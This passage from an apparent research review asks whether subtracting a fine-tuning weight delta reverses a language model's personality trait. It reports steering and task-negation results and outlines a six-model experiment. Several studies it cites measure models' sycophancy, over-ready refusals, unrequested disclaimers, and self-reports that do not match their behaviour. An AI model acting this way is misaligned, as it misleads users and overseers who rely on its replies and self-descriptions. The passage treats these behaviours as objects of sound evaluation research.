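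Across 240 such transfers, a step of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target task, and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A step of 1 lowered it by 35.2 points on the target task, and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the control tasks. A finer sweep of step sizes on 160 of these transfers, into four of the models, gave the following average changes in percentage points.

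| Step | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −12.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −22.1 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| 0.75 | −28.5 | −2.7 | −5.0 |
| 1 | −32.9 | −5.1 | −8.4 |
| 1.5 | −38.9 | −11.0 | −16.3 |
| 2 | −43.0 | −18.1 | −24.5 |
| 4 | −51.0 | −42.8 | −50.0 |

Doubling the step from 0.5 to 1 increased the loss on the target task by about half but nearly quadrupled the loss on ImageNet. The ImageNet result roughly matches the quadratic growth that the Taylor expansion predicts for damage to a skill near its peak.

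Beyond a step size of 1, the edit was no longer selective. Increasing the step from 1 to 1.5 lowered the target task's score by another 6.0 points, but it also lowered CIFAR-100 by 5.9 and ImageNet by 7.9. Going from 2 to 4 lowered the target score by 8 more points and each control score by about 25. Park and Cho recommend the smallest step that removes as much of the target task as one wants, which is more cautious than taking the largest step within a limit.

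The largest step in the table that meets the 95% rule depends on the control task. It is 0.75 with CIFAR-100 but only 0.5 with ImageNet. The two control tasks differ much more under ordinary subtraction of a weight change, which Park and Cho tested for comparison. At a step of 1, it lowered accuracy on the target task from 58.3% to 28.2%. The edited models kept 98% of their ImageNet accuracy but only 83% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy, so an experimenter who checked only ImageNet would have approved an edit that did considerable damage. Something similar happened in a language model with Perin and colleagues' hallucination edit, where performance on mathematics collapsed while general knowledge barely fell.

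The same step size also affected models differently. At a step size of 1, one model lost 27.6 points on the target task and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while another lost 38.2 and 8.1. A step size that is safe for one model may therefore be too large for another.

These are image classifiers, so their numbers don't predict how far anyone can push an agreeableness delta. Like the robots' skills, these tasks have no opposite. At a step of 4, average accuracy on the target tasks was 7.3%, while uniform random guessing would score about 4.7%. Even this extreme step only reduced the models to roughly guessing and did not make them systematically avoid the right answer. The method of sweeping the step size, using several controls and looking at the whole curve does carry over to traits. A trait score can pass through neutral to the other side, and testing a single coefficient can't show whether it would.

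### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of personality test. In an inventory, respondents rate statements about themselves on a fixed scale. In a situational judgment test, they read about a situation, such as coming across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and choose or write an answer saying what they would do. Inventories are much easier to score, and most of the evidence on whether self-descriptions predict behaviour is about inventories.

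The evidence that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior is weak. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models a Big Five inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then set them tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, about what chance would give. Instructing a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often it gave way to a user's opinion.

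Big Five scores predict specific behaviour only weakly in people as well, so the choice of questionnaire could be at fault. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models by comparing Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour in the task that followed. Across 88 combinations of model, task and trait, the Big Five items produced three significant correlations, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one had the expected sign. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. In separate conversations the correlation largely disappeared, which suggests that the models were mostly staying consistent with answers still in their context.

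Human personality terms might also be the wrong ones for describing a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that chatbots do have, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, but their answers correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their actual replies. Human raters and language-model judges agreed with each other at 0.51. The correlation between self-report and human ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40.

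These experiments compared different models, or one model under small changes of prompt and sampling, but none tested weight edits. A large edit might change behaviour enough for even a poor questionnaire to detect. However, in *Personality in weight space*, scores on the standard inventory barely differed between adapters for opposite poles.

Sun and colleagues' interviews avoid self-ratings but still rely on the model's descriptions of itself. If a subtracted model answers that it rarely worries, that is evidence about how it describes itself, and Han and colleagues found with an agreeable persona that self-descriptions can change while behaviour stays the same. Asking the model to reply to a worried friend, or to plan for a deadline it will probably miss, would test the trait more directly.

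Language-model judges need checking as well. One of the five factors in Contreras's study covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. On that factor, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. An experimenter who used only language-model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The sample of 25 models is small and this was a single uncorrected comparison, but the gap is a good reason to have people score some of the replies.

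### Steering the Big Five in both directions

*Not Neurotic Enough!*, a 2026 conference talk by Sheta, compares several ways of steering the activations of small Llama chat models toward the high and low poles of each Big Five trait. Activation addition, which adds a multiple of a trait direction to the model's activations, was the only method that reliably both strengthened and weakened traits. Directional ablation, which deletes the component along that direction, and probe steering, which takes its direction from a classifier trained to recognise the trait, had partial effects at best. *The Steerable Self*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports that activation addition raised judge scores by about 25% on average at the best layer.

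These methods use much the same direction, so finding a direction that represents a trait isn't enough to control it. The contrast with ablation matters for subtraction because ablation, like the projection methods for toxicity, removes the component along the direction but doesn't reverse it. Activation addition here is also closer to a two-sided delta than to a one-sided one, because its direction is the difference between average activations under contrasting conditions.

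Neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction, while agreeableness and extraversion were the easiest to steer. Chat models usually score low for neuroticism, which could explain why it was hard to lower but not why it was hard to raise. If subtraction barely changes neuroticism, an experimenter should therefore check whether any other method changes it in that model before attributing the weak effect to the reversed sign.

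Prompts can interfere with such comparisons. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality instructions in a prompt consistently overrode its Big Five steering vectors, and that personality was hard to change with either prompts or steering in settings such as customer service. The main test of a subtracted delta should therefore use ordinary prompts that assign no character, and a separate test should use prompts that ask for the trait.

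### A test with six models

To separate reversal from weakening and damage, an experimenter should begin with a trait near the middle of its scale. Many traits fail this requirement. Zeng and colleagues scored 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and found that 24 of them were already at 70 out of 100 or higher and rose by no more than 10 points under steering. With a suitable trait, such as extraversion in many chat models, the test compares six models:

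| Model | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The baseline for every measure |
| Delta added | Evidence that the delta contains the trait, and the other half of the odd and even parts |
| Delta subtracted | The edit being tested, at a range of steps |
| Direct training toward the opposite pole | The result that subtraction has to match |
| Control delta subtracted | The effect of removing the training format without the trait |
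| Random delta of equal size | The effect of disturbing the weights by the same distance |

The fine-tune toward the opposite pole should use the same prompts, number of examples and writer as the fine-tune that produced the delta. The experimenter should also scale the opposite fine-tune's weight change up and down, and compare the two methods at equal trait scores. Otherwise a weak fine-tune makes subtraction look better than it is, as probably happened with neuroticism in Sun and colleagues' results.

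To make the control delta, the experimenter fine-tunes the starting model on the same prompts, but with replies that express neither the trait nor its opposite. Subtracting this delta shows how much of the change comes from losing the format. The experimenter needs to choose the replies carefully, because Baines and colleagues' control adapter may have had a personality of its own.

A random delta can be too gentle or too harsh a comparison. Ilharco and colleagues' random weight change had no effect on GPT-2 Large. Park and Cho instead generated random output changes as large as the real ones and built an edit to produce them. Adding that edit cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.8% to 33.0%. Random weight changes mostly fall along directions that hardly affect the output, whereas Park and Cho built their edit to change it. For an adapter, a fair comparison keeps the delta's rank and singular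 values in each weight matrix and randomises only the directions.

### Four things to measure

The trait score should come from open-ended replies to everyday situations. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote each reply rates it on a scale from one pole through neutral to the other, or marks it as giving no evidence. People should score a sample of the replies, and a second judge model should score all of them. The experimenter should also report the share of replies that clearly show the opposite trait. In the earlier example with warm, neutral and hostile replies, the reversal ratio for the warm delta was 3.6 when calculated from the average score, but only about 0.29 when calculated from the share of hostile replies.

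Coherence needs its own score, and the length limit should be high enough for replies to finish. In *Personality in weight space*, about 59% of replies hit the limit and stopped mid-sentence. If subtraction makes replies longer, more will be cut off, and a judge could mistake this for damage to the model.

The disclaimer rate is the share of replies in which the model declines to answer as a person. Sun and colleagues noticed such replies after subtraction but didn't count them. The experimenter can count them by searching for key phrases, but someone has to check the phrase list against human readers' judgments. Contreras found that a phrase list for disclaimers agreed moderately with people's ratings of verbosity, while a list for refusals correlated negatively (−0.42) with their ratings of caution. The experimenter should then calculate the trait score with and without the disclaimers.

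Tests of skill should include written mathematics as well as multiple-choice questions. A change of personality can also affect skills even if the edit does no damage. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) steered models toward the high and low poles of traits and measured an average performance gap of about 12% for openness and extraversion, 8% for agreeableness and 4% for neuroticism. A model might do worse on a test simply because it has become incurious. The right comparison for judging whether subtraction damaged the model is therefore a model trained directly to have the opposite trait.

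### What each outcome looks like

| Measure | Opposite trait | Weakened trait | Broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score as the step grows | Passes neutral and approaches the score after direct training | Levels off near neutral | Erratic, or moves the same way whether the delta is added or subtracted |
| Replies that clearly show the opposite trait | About as common as after direct training | Nearly as rare as in the starting model | Rare, or hidden among replies that the judge can't score |
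| Coherence | Close to the directly trained model | Close to the starting model | Well below both |
| Disclaimers | About as rare as after direct training | May rise | May rise or fall |
| Skills | Close to the directly trained model | Close to the starting model | Fall on several unrelated tests |

A reversal should also depend on the trait part of the delta. If subtracting the control delta moves the trait score almost as far as subtracting the trait's delta, most of the change came from the format. If subtracting the random delta moves the score almost as far, almost any disturbance to the weights would have had much the same effect.

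Mixed results are likely. A model might become disagreeable at a step of 0.8 and incoherent at 1.2, which would mean subtraction worked within a narrow range. Or disclaimers might rise sharply while coherence and skills hold up, which would mean the model has only stopped speaking as a person. In that case, if the replies without disclaimers clearly show the opposite trait, the delta reversed it. If there are too few such replies to tell, the experimenter needs prompts that ask for a reaction to someone else's situation rather than a description of the model's own feelings.

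The experimenter should fix the cut-offs before seeing the results. For example, a reversal could require a ratio of at least 0.8 on the count of opposite replies, with coherence and every skill at 95% or more of the directly trained model's level. Any such cut-offs are partly arbitrary, so Zeng and colleagues moved each of theirs up and down by 5 points and checked whether traits changed category. The margin of error should also reflect the number of questions as well as the number of replies, since ten replies to one question mostly repeat the same test. Jin and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the questions at random, which shows how much the result depends on the particular situations tested.
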